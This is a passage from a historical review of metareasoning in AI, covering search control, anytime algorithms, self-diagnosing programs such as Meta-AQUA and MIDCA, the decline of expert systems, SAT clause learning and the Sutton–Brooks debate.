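Calculating this for every possible sequence of steps would bring back the original difficulty, so Russell and Wefald made two simplifying assumptions. According to CogSci Summaries, a collection of student notes, the program considers only individual steps, which makes it "meta-greedy." It also values each step as if it will have to act immediately afterward, which is the single-step assumption.

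The single-step assumption can make a program stop too soon. Suppose the opponent has two good replies to a move, and each holds the move's rating down to 4. Discovering that one reply is weaker than it looked does not raise the rating, because the opponent can still use the other. Examining either reply alone therefore has zero value, even if examining both might raise the rating to 7. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald acknowledged that the assumption is untenable in general.

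They nevertheless used it in MGSS*, a program that plays the board game Othello. MGSS* played against alpha-beta search, the standard method, which looks a fixed number of moves ahead and skips branches that cannot affect the result. Both programs evaluated positions the same way. MGSS* won clearly and examined significantly fewer positions.

MGSS* had to generate all the replies to a move at once, even if the first was enough to show that the move was bad. *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 1990) described a version, MGSS2, that looked at one reply at a time and so had to rate positions it had only partly examined. If it had examined three of ten replies, one of the other seven might well be stronger for the opponent, so it rated the position somewhat below the worst result so far. It also ran quick tests to discard positions that could not change the choice of move,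 and calculated the value of further steps only for the rest.

MGSS2 played two short tournaments against alpha-beta:

| Alpha-beta's search depth | Games won by MGSS2 | Games won by alpha-beta | Positions examined by MGSS2 | Positions examined by alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 9,280 | 44,866 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 |

At depth 6, MGSS2 examined about 60 times fewer positions than its opponent. This is a much larger effect than PRODIGY's speedup, and it grew with search depth, as it should with good control. The evidence that MGSS2 also played better is weak, since a player only as good as its opponent would win at least six of eight games about one time in seven. Russell had also adjusted the penalty for time in each tournament so that MGSS2 would play at least as well as its opponent. The figures count positions rather than seconds, so they leave out the extra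 calculations MGSS2 did to decide which positions to examine.

The program could make these estimates quickly because people had done much of the work beforehand. Statistics from Othello positions showed how much a rating was likely to change after a closer look, and Russell stored many of the results in tables. The regress stopped there because the program did not reason about whether to use the tables or how accurate they were. Using the method for another game would require new statistics.

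Alpha-beta and its variants still dominate Othello programs, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, which mentions MGSS* as an alternative.

### Answers that improve with time

Russell and Wefald's program could stop at any time because it always had a current best move. Many other programs had no answer until they finished. In *Intelligent Real-Time Problem-Solving*, a study for the US Air Force, Stanley Rosenschein (1990) identified this as a serious weakness of expert systems. Their chains of inference varied so much in length that nobody could guarantee an answer by a deadline.

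An anytime algorithm can be stopped at any moment and still give a usable answer. Eric Horvitz described the idea in 1987 as flexible computation, and Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the term "anytime algorithm" in 1988. Stanley Rosenschein's study lists three useful properties: the answer improves over time, the improvement is gradual, and the answer is eventually correct. A common example is a chess program that searches one move ahead, then two, then three, and keeps the best move from the last search it completed.

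The same trick works for any method that needs to know its time limit in advance. The program runs the method with a limit of one second, then two, four, eight and so on, and keeps the latest finished answer. If someone interrupts the program after the first second, its last completed run will have had more than a quarter of the elapsed time.

Horvitz was interested in medical decisions, where delay can harm the patient. One method he worked on calculates upper and lower bounds on a probability in a belief network and gradually tightens them. Suppose a doctor should treat a disease if its probability is above 30 percent, and after two seconds the bounds are 35 and 80 percent. The probability is still very uncertain, but both bounds are above 30 percent, so further calculation can't change the decision and the program should stop.

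Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, worked out when to stop in less clear-cut cases. In one of their models, a complete answer is worth 1, and the answer after t seconds is worth 1 − exp(−kt), where k measures how fast it improves. Each second of delay costs c. The net value is greatest at:

t = ln(k/c) / k

If k is 0.1 and c is 0.04, the program should think for 9.16 seconds, and the net value is 0.23. If the case is twice as urgent, with c at 0.08, it should think for only 2.23 seconds, and the net value falls to 0.02. If c is 0.1 or more, it should act at once. A program that misjudged the urgency and took 9.16 seconds when c was 0.08 would end up with a net value of about −0.13, which is worse than not thinking at all.

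This is mathematically the same problem as the choice between the two car checks. With k = 1 and c = 2/W, the formula gives ln(W/2), which is the optimal effort found there. In both cases the program should stop when thinking a moment longer would lose at least as much as it gains.

Horvitz and Breese then let the program spend some of its time planning how to solve the problem, so that the solution itself would go faster. In a simple case of another of their models, the net value after m seconds of planning and s seconds of solving is:

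1 − 1/[(1 + m)s] − c(m + s)

With c at 0.008, the program does best to plan for four seconds and solve for five, for a net value of 0.89. Without planning, it does best to work for about 11 seconds, for a net value of only 0.82. At eight times the urgency, the best planning time falls to 1.5 seconds. So the share of its time that a program should spend on metareasoning isn't fixed, and can be nearly half or none.

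They dealt with the regress by making the top level a formula. Substituting k and c takes the same short time for every problem (0.01 seconds in the example), and they included that time in the total cost. But someone still has to find out how fast an answer improves and how much delay costs. Makers of language models face a similar question when they set a thinking budget.

### Choosing the program instead of the thought

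In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good had defined a "type II" rationality, which maximizes expected utility after taking into account the time and effort deliberation takes. Russell and Subramanian saw a problem with applying this standard to one decision at a time, because a program would have to find the best possible line of thought, which could take far longer than following it. A program that settled for a worse line of thought to save time would no longer meet the standard.

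Their alternative, bounded optimality, applies to the whole program. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program on the same machine would do better on average in the same environment. It may make poor decisions in some cases, as long as any program that avoided those decisions would lose more elsewhere. By contrast, a chess program that always finds the right move eventually may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

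Under this definition the designer does the optimizing in advance, and the program need not reason about its own reasoning unless doing so improves its results. Russell and Subramanian showed how to construct such programs for a simple class of machines, using a model of an automated mail-sorting facility as their example. The sorting machine has to read each address before the item must go into a bin. The designer chooses which recognition methods to run, and in what order, based on how long each takes and how often it succeeds. The same quantities determined W for the mechanic, but here the designer works them out once, for all the mail the machine is likely to see.

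## Programs that diagnosed their own reasoning failures, from 1990

In most of the programs described so far, the meta level helped to choose the next step. From about 1990, several groups used it to work out why earlier reasoning had gone wrong, so that the program could change its knowledge and avoid repeating the mistake. The vehicle-monitoring testbed had diagnosed its own faults, but mainly to finish the task at hand. PRODIGY had learned from bad choices, but it explained them using its knowledge of the task, which it treated as correct. The newer programs allowed for knowledge that was false, missing, or stored where they could not find it.

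The process starts with an expectation failure, a mismatch between what the program expected and what happened. The program then looks for the part of its reasoning that caused the mismatch, a step researchers call blame assignment.

### Meta-AQUA and the barking dog

*Introspective multistrategy learning* (Cox and Ram, 1999) described Meta-AQUA, a program that read simple stories and tried to explain what the characters did. As it read, it recorded a trace of its reasoning, including the questions it posed, the knowledge it used to answer them and its reasons for each decision. It also had a library of failure patterns. Each pattern linked a kind of failure to likely causes and to learning goals, which are specific changes the program should make to its own knowledge.

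Meta-AQUA distinguished five kinds of failure. An outcome might contradict the program's explanation, or an expected event might never happen. The program might try to explain something and find no explanation, or detect only afterward that it should have tried. It might also succeed when it had expected to fail.

A story generator gave Meta-AQUA stories about a musician named Elvis who sometimes smoked marijuana, the family he was staying with, and a police officer who often brought a dog. The program had knowledge of ordinary dogs but not police dogs.

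1. The police dog barks at a vase. Meta-AQUA's definition of barking requires a living target, so it asks why the dog barked.
2. The only explanation it has is that dogs bark when something threatens them. It guesses that the vase threatened the dog, finds nothing to confirm this, and puts the question aside.
3. The officer takes marijuana from the vase and arrests Elvis. The story then states that the dog barks at the vase if it detects the drug, which contradicts the guess.
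4. Meta-AQUA finds a failure pattern that fits the trace. The pattern points to three faults: the definition of barking is too narrow, the correct explanation was missing, and memory supplied one that did not apply.
5. The pattern sets two learning goals. One is to reconcile the definition of barking with the vase. The other is to separate the two explanations, so that each comes up only in the right circumstances.
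6. A planner puts the learning steps in order. Meta-AQUA first widens the definition to cover barking at any physical object. It then generalizes the new explanation to dogs that detect contraband in containers, stores it, and adjusts when it will retrieve each explanation.

The program has to change its definition of barking before it files the explanations, because otherwise it would use an outdated definition to file them.

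In a later story, a dog barks at a refrigerator, and Meta-AQUA predicts, before the story mentions contraband, that the police will find some. But when a dog barks at a rug, the program again fails to explain the barking, because a rug is neither alive nor a container. It treats the explanation as missing and tries to learn one. While storing the result, it finds the similar explanation it already had and merges the two into a rule about dogs barking at possible hiding places. Cox and Ram used this case to argue that a fixed table of symptoms and repairs would not be enough, since the program cannot determine at the outset whether an explanation is missing or just hard to find.

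### What the story experiments tested

Cox and Ram ran three versions of the program on six random sequences of stories, 166 stories in all. For each odd or interesting event, the program got one point for asking a question, another for giving any answer, and a third if the researcher judged the answer correct. The full version used learning goals to plan its repairs. A second version diagnosed failures the same way but applied the repairs in random order, without learning goals. The third did not learn.

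| | Learning goals | Random order | No learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score over six sequences | 93.7 | 76.0 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers in the fourth sequence | 25 | 7 | 1 |
| Attempts to learn in the fourth sequence | 8 | 26 | 0 |

The full version scored highest in every sequence, though its lead over the random version ranged from 4 to 37 points. The fourth sequence, which Cox and Ram examined in detail, had the most interactions between learning steps, so it shows the method at its most useful.

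These results support planning the repairs, but they do not show what diagnosis contributed, because both learning versions used it and the third version did not learn. Cox and Ram noted that they had yet to test the program without blame assignment. Random order is also a weak baseline, like the coin toss in the analysis of the two car checks. A fixed rule to change definitions before filing explanations might have produced much of the gain without any planning.

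Cox and Ram also concluded that learning in an arbitrary order can be worse than not learning. In the fourth sequence, this happened on one story out of 24, by a score of seven to six. Their stronger finding is that the random version tried to learn more than three times as often and got far fewer answers right. The scores leave out computing time, and the researchers acknowledged that recording traces, diagnosing failures and planning repairs took considerable computation. They did not determine when the benefit would justify it.

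A program sometimes needs to respond to an unexpected event by acting on the world instead of repairing its knowledge. Cox (2005), in *Perpetual Self-Aware Cognitive Agents*, put Meta-AQUA into an agent called INTRO, which lived in a corridor with a monster. When the monster screamed, INTRO concluded that the monster was hungry and planned to feed it. Changing INTRO's definition of screaming would not have stopped the screams. But INTRO did not choose between the two responses, because Cox had programmed it always to change the world.

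### The metacognitive loop

Michael Anderson, Don Perlis and their colleagues in Maryland thought that a program could often recover without a detailed diagnosis. Their metacognitive loop has three steps: note that something is wrong, assess it, and guide a response into place. The response may be as simple as asking for help or working on something else.

One of their programs took spoken-style commands about trains. When told to send "the Metro" to Boston, the original version replied only that it could not process the request. The version with the loop identified the unknown word and asked what it meant. Once the user explained that "the Metro" was another name for the Metroliner, the program carried out the command.

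Anderson, Oates and colleagues (2006), in *The metacognitive loop I*, tested the idea on a program that used reinforcement learning. The learner moved around a grid of eight by eight squares, with a reward in each of two opposite corners. It kept an estimated value for every move from every square and updated it after each move:

new value = old value + 0.5 × (reward + 0.9 × best value from the next square − old value)

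It usually took the move with the highest value, but 5 percent of the time moved at random to explore. After 10,000 moves, the researchers abruptly changed the rewards. They tried 22 such changes, with 20 runs of each.

Suppose one corner was worth 10 and the other −10, and the two values swap. The learner soon stops entering the corner that is now worth −10, but the squares around it keep their high values for a while, so the learner keeps returning to them. It has also learned to avoid the other corner, so it finds the new reward there only through a lucky random move. A standard learner does recover, but slowly.

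After three unexpected rewards, the simplest version of the loop threw away everything the learner had learned. This helped after large changes but did harm after small ones. For example, if the rewards changed from 19 and 21 to 21 and 19, the old values were still nearly right, and starting again wasted them. Another version also watched for long waits and falling average rewards. It caught large changes sooner, but it also discarded its knowledge over minor problems, sometimes several times in one run.

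The most sophisticated version scored each of three anomalies before responding. An above-average reward that had turned negative scored 4, an unusually long wait for a reward scored 2, and a small difference in a reward scored 1. If the total was more than 7, the learner started over. Otherwise, it temporarily made more random moves. For example, one reward that had turned negative and two long waits add up to 8, so the learner would start over. Three small differences add up to 3, so it would raise its share of random moves by 30 percentage points, then lower it over the next 2,000 moves.

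The table gives the average reward after the change as a fraction of the best possible.

| Response to a change | Performance |
|---|---|
| Standard learning only | 0.530 |
| Start over after three unexpected rewards | 0.545 |
| Start over, with more sensitive detection | 0.546 |
| Explore much more for 2,000 moves | 0.510 |
| Explore more, then gradually less | 0.526 |
| Assess the change, then choose a response | 0.567 |

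Assessing the change improved on standard learning by about 7 percent, a modest gain, though Anderson and colleagues reported that the loop added almost no computation. They developed each version after seeing how earlier ones handled the same 22 changes, so the gain might be smaller on new changes. The ranking also depends on how long the learner has to recover. Heavy exploration did worst over the 10,000 moves after the change, but over the last 2,000 it reached 0.70, compared with 0.60 for standard learning.

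According to the researchers, the loop improves performance only if the number of real problems it detects, multiplied by the average gain from responding, exceeds the number of false alarms multiplied by their average loss. If a justified restart gains 300 points of reward and a needless one loses 100, the loop helps as long as there are fewer than three false alarms for every real problem. As with PRODIGY's learned rules, whether the loop helps depends on how often its knowledge applies, which a designer may not know in advance.

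### MIDCA's two cycles

Cox and Perlis later worked together on MIDCA, the metacognitive integrated dual-cycle architecture. In *MIDCA*, Cox, Alavi and colleagues (2016) reported results for its ordinary reasoning but only early results for its metacognition. In *Computational Metacognition*, Cox, Mohammad and colleagues (2021) presented the first complete version of both.

In its first cycle, MIDCA perceives the world, interprets what it finds, checks which goals it has achieved, commits to new ones, plans and acts. After each of these six phases, it runs a second cycle that examines a trace of the first and can change how MIDCA reasons. The second cycle uses expectations about mental steps, such as that if MIDCA has a goal before planning, it should have a plan afterward. If there is no plan, MIDCA looks for an explanation and sets a goal to fix the problem, perhaps by switching to another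 planning method, changing the original goal or learning something.

Cox and colleagues demonstrated this with a gardening agent that had to kill invasive plants and preserve native ones. The agent did not know that herbicide also kills plants in neighboring squares. When it sprayed a weed and a native plant died, the death was an ordinary surprise about the world, and the second cycle became involved only when the agent tried and failed to explain it. A stored pattern linked such a failure, when the agent had sprayed and nobody else was nearby, to incomplete knowledge of spraying. The second cycle therefore set a goal to learn more about spraying and ran a standard learning program on examples from the failed plans. The program might find, for example, that spraying a square also affects the square to its north, which the agent would add to its knowledge. If another gardener had been spraying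 nearby, the agent could have blamed that gardener, and the second cycle would have found nothing wrong.

The researchers compared this agent with one that had no metacognition. They ran two experiments of 2,000 trials each, with 1 to 20 goals per trial. The metacognitive agent achieved a larger share of its goals in both experiments. Its advantage was greater when native plants outnumbered invasive ones three to one than when the ratio was three to two, because more native plants stood next to weeds.

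The agent without metacognition could not learn at all, so it kept killing native plants in the same way. The experiments show that it helps to know what herbicide does, but not that an agent needs a second cycle to find out. A fairer comparison would have used an agent that ran the same learning program after every failed plan, without a trace or stored patterns. Cox and colleagues considered such a comparison problematic because they regard deliberate learning as metacognitive in itself. That definition is defensible, but it leaves the value of the extra machinery untested. In the gardening example, the second cycle produced a plan with only one step, which was to run the learning program.

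### Expectations and repairs

Checking outcomes can catch mistakes that Soar's impasses and ONCOCIN's rule checker would miss. Suppose the car-repair program recommends a new starter motor for a seized engine and predicts that the car will start after the repair. If the car still does not start, the program has evidence of a mistake, even though none of its rules mentions seized engines. Anderson and colleagues gave a similar example of a robot that drove into a fence during a road race. Its sensors could not detect the fence, and it kept trying to move forward. Checking for the expected forward progress would have revealed the problem, even if nobody had foreseen the fence.

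These programs can detect a mistake only if the outcome violates an expectation that someone supplied or the program learned. If the story about the vase had ended without explaining the bark, nothing would have corrected Meta-AQUA's guess. The learner on the grid cannot detect an improvement in a corner it never visits. Even a bad plan satisfies MIDCA's expectation that planning will produce a plan. Feedback can also come too late, as with MYCIN's cholera patient, whose death might have been the first sign of a mistake.

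The programs could also choose only from the causes or repairs they had. Meta-AQUA's patterns covered faults in its knowledge and its retrieval of that knowledge, but not poor goals, faulty reasoning methods or misleading input, which Cox and Ram had also listed as possible causes. The most sophisticated learner on the grid could only start over or explore more. Anderson and colleagues expected a small set of general responses to handle most problems, and asking a person for help is a good one when somebody can answer. They also described a satellite that mission control had told to turn away from Earth but forgotten to tell to turn back, so it could receive no further instructions. An expectation of regular contact could have alerted it to the problem, but it would still have needed a way to recover without help.

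## Why the architectures lost ground after 1987

University researchers kept building self-monitoring programs through the 1990s and beyond, but by then many companies were giving up on expert systems. Those systems had been the main practical reason to study control, because a system with thousands of rules needed a good way to choose which to apply, and companies that abandoned them no longer had that problem.

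### What declined, and when

Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, traced what became of the first commercial expert systems, which companies built in the early and mid-1980s. Gill used a telephone survey to locate the sample, a subset of the systems in a 1987 catalog. By 1992 most had fallen into disuse, while about a third continued to thrive. If the rate was steady, about one in five of the remaining systems fell out of use each year. It is hard to judge this loss without knowing how long ordinary business software lasted at the time.

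Investment also fell. Forecasters had predicted a $4 billion market, but Gill reported that the actual market was an order of magnitude smaller. Many vendors failed or reorganized, and major companies cut back. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* reported three hard years for makers of Lisp machines (computers designed for the main AI programming language) and for most sellers of expert-system tools, while vendors of conventional hardware had done well. This newsletter review of 1989 relied partly on vendors' figures and called its method "less than scientific." One toolmaker, IntelliCorp, later moved into object-oriented programming, which was a better fit for its product according to Software Memories' *AI memories*.

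Expert systems were still spreading, however, while the firms that sold the tools were failing. As late as 1987, Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal's *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* described its system as one of "a very few" rule-based expert systems ever to become operational. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found records of 440 in use, and 97 percent of the papers it drew on had appeared since 1986. People tend to write about a system when it is new, so the 440 probably include many that companies later dropped.

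Research on metareasoning seems to have continued after 1987 while its share of the field shrank. Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues (2025), in *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts*, found that new designs had appeared steadily since the 1990s. In publications up to 2023, they counted 35 architectures that kept records of their own reasoning, or about one a year. That output is tiny compared with the growth of machine learning over the same period.

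### Program size, overhead and upkeep

One explanation is that most programs were too small to need control knowledge. Davis had made this point about MYCIN. d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins surveyed British business applications for the Alvey Directorate, a government research program, and found the working projects "relatively simple in form and scope." According to Doorenbos and colleagues, most production systems in 1992 still had only hundreds of rules. The only one they knew of with more than 10,000 was XCON, the production version of R1, which configured computers for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC).

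By most measures, XCON succeeded at a job for which DEC had failed to write a conventional program. By 1986, it had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 percent accuracy and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*.

XCON, the largest program, also suggests that small size was not the only reason builders could ignore control. If it had been, XCON should have had trouble choosing among its rules. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) identifies upkeep as its most serious drawback. DEC estimated that 40 to 50 percent of the product knowledge changed every year. When XCON had about 6,000 rules, that would have meant revising roughly ten to twelve of them every working day. The knowledge was too complex for any one person to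 maintain, so DEC divided the rules into modules, let people specialize, and developed a new rule language to make changes easier. A company saving $25 million a year could afford this, but most expert systems saved far less.

Wright and colleagues wanted to avoid the same trouble at AT&T, where some products changed almost as fast. Their program, PROSE, configured telephone equipment. They wrote the facts about each product in C-Classic, a language for describing things and how they can be combined, and kept those facts separate from the procedures that used them. PROSE could use the same facts to produce a configuration or to check a customer's own, and C-Classic caught many contradictions automatically. Specifications for one product had usually taken 7 to 14 days to reach the factory, but PROSE could send a valid order at the push of a button.

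Clancey had argued for much the same separation in NEOMYCIN. The upkeep problem is therefore evidence against plain rules more than against an explicit meta level. A meta level might have made XCON easier to change, but PROSE worked without a body of strategy rules. C-Classic had no negation and no true "or," partly to keep inference tractable, much as Soar's developers restricted what chunks could express. If a language's designers rule out slow inferences, the program has less need to decide which inferences are worth making.

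Overhead explains particular setbacks better than it explains the overall decline. By the mid-1990s researchers had workable remedies for Soar's slow-to-match chunks and PRODIGY's useless rules, and PROTEAN had shown that planning could be worth the time it took. Commercial programs also had little metareasoning to slow them down, and its overhead cannot explain why companies abandoned systems without it. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) observed in *Expert Systems* that working systems rarely indicated the limits of their knowledge. They also found that systems that reasoned from first principles were too slow for real use, which may have discouraged builders from adding another layer of reasoning.

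### Statistical methods and robots without plans

Speech recognition is the clearest case of hand-written knowledge losing to statistics. After 1980, researchers increasingly used hidden Markov models, which represent speech as a sequence of unseen states. They estimated from recordings how likely each state was to follow another and to produce a given sound. Harpy, which did best in the DARPA competition in 1976, had relied on a grammar and pronunciations that people had written, so Sutton (2019) compresses the history when he describes hidden Markov models in *The Bitter Lesson* as the winners of that competition. The statistical systems searched much as Harpy did, but they learned from data much of what its designers had written by hand.

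Sutton says the same shift to statistical methods spread through the rest of language processing "gradually over decades." That is too slow to explain why companies dropped expert systems between 1987 and 1992, and AT&T's successor to the XCON approach was also hand-written. The shift better explains what happened in research. TEIRESIAS needed rules whose conditions it could read, and NEOMYCIN needed facts stored as explicit relations. A model that learns its knowledge as numbers has neither, so most of the earlier techniques for controlling reasoning could not be applied to it.

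Robotics produced a more direct attack on deliberation. Shakey, an early robot, had built a symbolic model of its surroundings and used it to plan its actions. In 1986 Rodney Brooks proposed the subsumption architecture, which connects sensors to actions through layers of simple behavior. The lowest layer might avoid objects, and the next might make the robot wander. All the layers run at once without a central planner, and a higher layer can block or replace a lower one's signals. Brooks argued that a robot doesn't need a detailed internal model of the world because it can keep checking the world itself. Robots of this kind included Herbert, which collected soda cans, and Genghis, which walked on six legs.

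Oren Etzioni, who had also criticized PRODIGY, replied in *Intelligence without Robots* that robots were neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research. He argued that operating systems and databases were real environments too, and that experiments in them required less money and expertise.

Brooks had shown that a robot could do useful things in real time without deliberating, but this has little bearing on a program that configures computers or prescribes antibiotics. His robots also still had a control problem. Their designer settled it in advance, as Russell and Subramanian's designer did for the mail-sorting machine, by deciding which layers could override which. This became difficult with many layers, and the robots' lack of memory and symbols made complex tasks and language hard for them. Reactive robots probably made planning less fashionable, but they did not replace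 the programs that metareasoning had served.

Gill's findings on why companies stopped using their systems are the most useful evidence for choosing between these explanations. The main reasons seemed to be that users did not accept the systems, developers left, organizations changed their priorities, and projects ran into trouble moving from development to maintenance. The systems had not generally failed to meet their technical or economic goals. If overhead or poor control had been the main cause, technical failure should have been much more prominent.

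Gill classed these problems as managerial, but some of them overlap with the cost of upkeep. When a developer leaves, a company loses the person who knows why each rule is there, and MYCIN showed how much of that knowledge could be missing from the rules themselves. The commercial decline therefore seems to have come mainly from oversold products, organizational trouble and expensive maintenance. Few of the products had used metareasoning, so these problems don't show whether it worked. The research decline was slower and fits the shift to learned knowledge better. Supporters of metareasoning also had few measurements to help them argue against that shift.

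### Thirty-five architectures, six tests

Nolte and colleagues wanted to know how programs store records of their own reasoning and whether using those records improves performance. They searched 16 databases, screened more than 5,000 search results and kept 101 relevant reports on the 35 architectures. They found a quantitative test that ran the same program with and without the technique for only six architectures, about 17 percent.

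In five of the six, the full version consistently did better. For example, a tutoring program based on the CARINA architecture recommended a valid resource 98 percent of the time with its memory records switched on and 71 percent with them off. The exception was ACT-R, where learning from stored episodes generally worsened performance on a problem-solving task unless the researchers randomized the problems or made them smaller.

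Five out of six is encouraging, but two of the five are Meta-AQUA and MIDCA, whose tests did not isolate the value of diagnosis. Researchers are also more likely to publish a test that their program passes. Almost all the experiments used very limited settings, such as MIDCA's garden of ten by ten squares. The only real-world experiment involved a robot that played games about as hard as tic-tac-toe.

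Many of the architectures outside the 17 percent were tested for other abilities, and the figure depends on which papers the search found. PRODIGY, for example, is among the 35, but Minton's timings of it with and without learned rules are not among the six tests. Nolte and colleagues also left out programs that their builders did not present as cognitive architectures.

Switching off part of a program is sometimes a poor way to test what that part contributes. SCADS, a model of how children learn to add, rearranges the steps of its method in 5 percent of runs and keeps any variation that is consistently more efficient. It could not learn without records of earlier runs, so switching them off would only compare a working model with a broken one. Nolte and colleagues suggest instead treating SCADS as a calculator and comparing it with a version that always adds by a fixed method.

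More seriously, no study compared any two of the architectures on this question, so Nolte and colleagues could not say which approaches worked best or deserved more research. Many builders took their ideas from human psychology rather than earlier programs, and so repeatedly reinvented the same techniques. Only about 40 percent of the architectures had a published formal or otherwise concrete description of their records, and only a minority had public source code. A newcomer in 2020 would have had trouble finding out whether Meta-AQUA's failure patterns were better than a simple count of anomalies, or even rebuilding both to check.

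The lack of shared tests probably slowed the field, but it may also have resulted from the field's small size, since a shared benchmark needs several groups willing to compete on it. Blackboard researchers agreed in 1987 that they lacked an accepted way to measure performance. Speech recognition, by contrast, had DARPA's targets, and from 2002 researchers on logical satisfiability had a regular competition that tested every program on the same pool of problems. The winners of that competition used methods that closely resemble some of the older work on metareasoning.

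### Solvers that learn from conflicts

Some researchers would say that the ideas never declined and that other fields absorbed them under other names. Satisfiability solvers are the strongest example. A satisfiability problem consists of true-or-false variables and a list of conditions on them, called clauses. The solver must find values that meet every clause or show that none exist. Engineers and mathematicians translate many other problems into this form, including some long-standing open questions in mathematics.

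The older solvers guessed a value for one variable, worked out what followed, guessed another, and backed up when they reached a contradiction. Since the mid-1990s the leading solvers have also learned a new clause from each contradiction, a method called conflict-driven clause learning. Krüger, Lorenz and Wörz (2022), in *Too much information*, explain it with an example that shortens to six variables, A to F, and four clauses:

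- If C is true, D is true.
- D and E are not both true.
- If F is true, E is true.
- B is true, or D is false, or F is true.

The solver proceeds as follows.

1. It guesses that A is true, which has no effect on these clauses.
2. It guesses that B is false. Nothing follows yet.
3. It guesses that C is true. D must then be true by the first clause, E must be false by the second, and F must be false by the third.
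4. The fourth clause now requires F to be true, because B is false and D is true. This is a contradiction.
5. The solver traces the contradiction backward. Every path from its latest guess, C, passes through D, and the only earlier guess involved is that B was false. It therefore learns a new clause: B is true or D is false.
6. It returns to the point where it had guessed B, withdrawing the guess about C. The new clause immediately makes D false, so C must be false too.

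The solver will never again try B false and D true together, whatever value it guesses for A. This is blame assignment, as in Meta-AQUA, and the solver stores the result much as Soar stores a chunk. But each learned clause follows logically from the original ones, so it is correct as long as they describe the problem correctly. Soar's chunks and Davis's meta-rules had no such guarantee.

Keeping too many clauses slows the solver even when they are all true, because it has to check them whenever it works out the consequences of a guess. This is the utility problem again. *Towards Learned Clauses Database Reduction Strategies Based on Dominance Relationship* (2017) reports that two leading solvers, MiniSat and Glucose, delete half of their learned clauses at each cleaning. MiniSat keeps the clauses that have played the largest part in recent conflicts. Glucose groups each guess with its consequences,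 counts how many of these groups a clause draws on, and prefers clauses with a low count. The clause in the example scores 2, because B belongs to the second guess and D to the third. *Characterization of Glue Variables in CDCL SAT Solving* (Chowdhury, Müller and You, 2019) explains that modern solvers never delete clauses with that score.

This test is much simpler than PRODIGY's or COMPOSER's. It does not estimate how much time a clause will save, and it takes almost no computation. Wrongly deleting a clause is also fairly safe, since the solver can learn it again, but Krüger and colleagues note that deleting too many destroys the benefit of learning.

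They also found that slower checking is not the only reason to forget learned clauses. They ran Glucose on a problem, collected every clause it learned, then added random selections of those clauses to the original problem and solved it again. On a surprising number of problems, the average run became much longer. The number of conflicts rose too, so slower checking could not be the whole explanation. Some selections led to extremely long runs, which pulled the average up. A solver normally chooses which clauses to keep, so random selections exaggerate the danger. But the result shows a problem beyond the slow matching of Soar's chunks, because these clauses were true and fairly quick to check, yet they sent the search in a worse direction.

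Clause learning resembles older metareasoning, but Krüger and colleagues trace it to two works of the mid-1990s that improved on a backtracking procedure, not to Soar or PRODIGY. Solvers are also far narrower than those systems. They track their guesses and conflicts but cannot check whether the problem makes sense, and people wrote the procedures that decide what to learn and forget. The form of self-monitoring that survived in solvers takes little computation, and researchers could measure its benefits on thousands of problems.

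### Choosing a method for each problem

No single solver is best on every problem, so a program can also gain by choosing among solvers. Rosenschein and Singh analyzed this choice for two methods, while algorithm-selection systems learn from data which solver to choose. *SATzilla* (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, 2011) describes a program that predicts how well each available solver will do on a problem and runs the most promising one. Versions of the program won three gold medals, one silver and one bronze in the 2007 competition.

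*Automated Algorithm Selection* (2018), a survey, explains how the 2007 version worked. It first ran up to two hand-picked solvers for a limited time. Many problems are easy enough to be solved at this stage, and choosing a solver for them would have wasted effort. If the problem was still unsolved, the program measured features of it, used them to predict each solver's performance, and ran the one with the best prediction. The time limit therefore served as a rough test of whether a problem justified the effort of choosing a solver.

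A later version, SATzilla2012, compared solvers in pairs and weighted each mistake in training by the time it lost. If one solver needs 10 seconds and the other 12, picking the slower one loses only 2 seconds, but if the slower one needs 1,000, picking it loses 990. This loss is the quantity W from the example of the two car checks. The mechanic had to estimate W for a single car, while SATzilla's builders could measure it by running all the solvers on a large set of past problems. The method still depends on new problems resembling the old ones.

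### Sutton's argument and Brooks's reply

Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, argued from 70 years of AI research that building in researchers' own knowledge helps at first, but progress then levels off and general methods that can use more computation overtake it. Massive search won in chess, and search combined with learning from self-play won in Go. In vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed features. Sutton concluded that designing programs around people's ideas of how their own minds work eventually fails.

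This counts strongly against much of the work on metareasoning. NEOMYCIN's strategy came from recordings of a physician teaching, and the builders of many later architectures took their designs from psychology. *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the related explanation that such methods were once central because limited computation forced people to simplify, much as a traffic light saves a driver from predicting the path of every car at a crossing. With more computation, a program can handle more of the detail itself.

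Metareasoning remains useful on faster computers. A machine that runs ten times faster also chooses its next step ten times faster, so the best share of its time to spend on choosing stays about the same. Faster computers do not, however, reduce the labor of writing and maintaining control knowledge by hand. Sutton's argument is therefore strong against meta-rules but weak against clause learning, in which the solver generates its own control knowledge and can produce more of it with more computation. Sutton favored building in "meta-methods" that can discover things for themselves, and named search and learning, both of which modern satisfiability solvers use, as the two that scale.

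About a week later Brooks, in *A Better Lesson*, replied that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. People had designed image-recognition networks to recognize an object wherever it appears in a picture, which would otherwise take far more computation to learn. They also chose the network's structure and collected and labeled the training data. Brooks thought a fair comparison should count the total cost of a solution, including this work and the electricity. He also expected slowing progress in chips to make Sutton's approach impractical. That prediction has held up poorly, since developers have gone on to train much larger models, but his point about hidden human work still applies. SATzilla's builders, for example, chose its first solvers by hand.

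*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of the wider dispute over scale and built-in structure, argues that most of the dispute has consisted of assertion and isolated demonstrations. Sutton gives historical examples but doesn't count the times when built-in knowledge won, and Brooks's reply is no more systematic.

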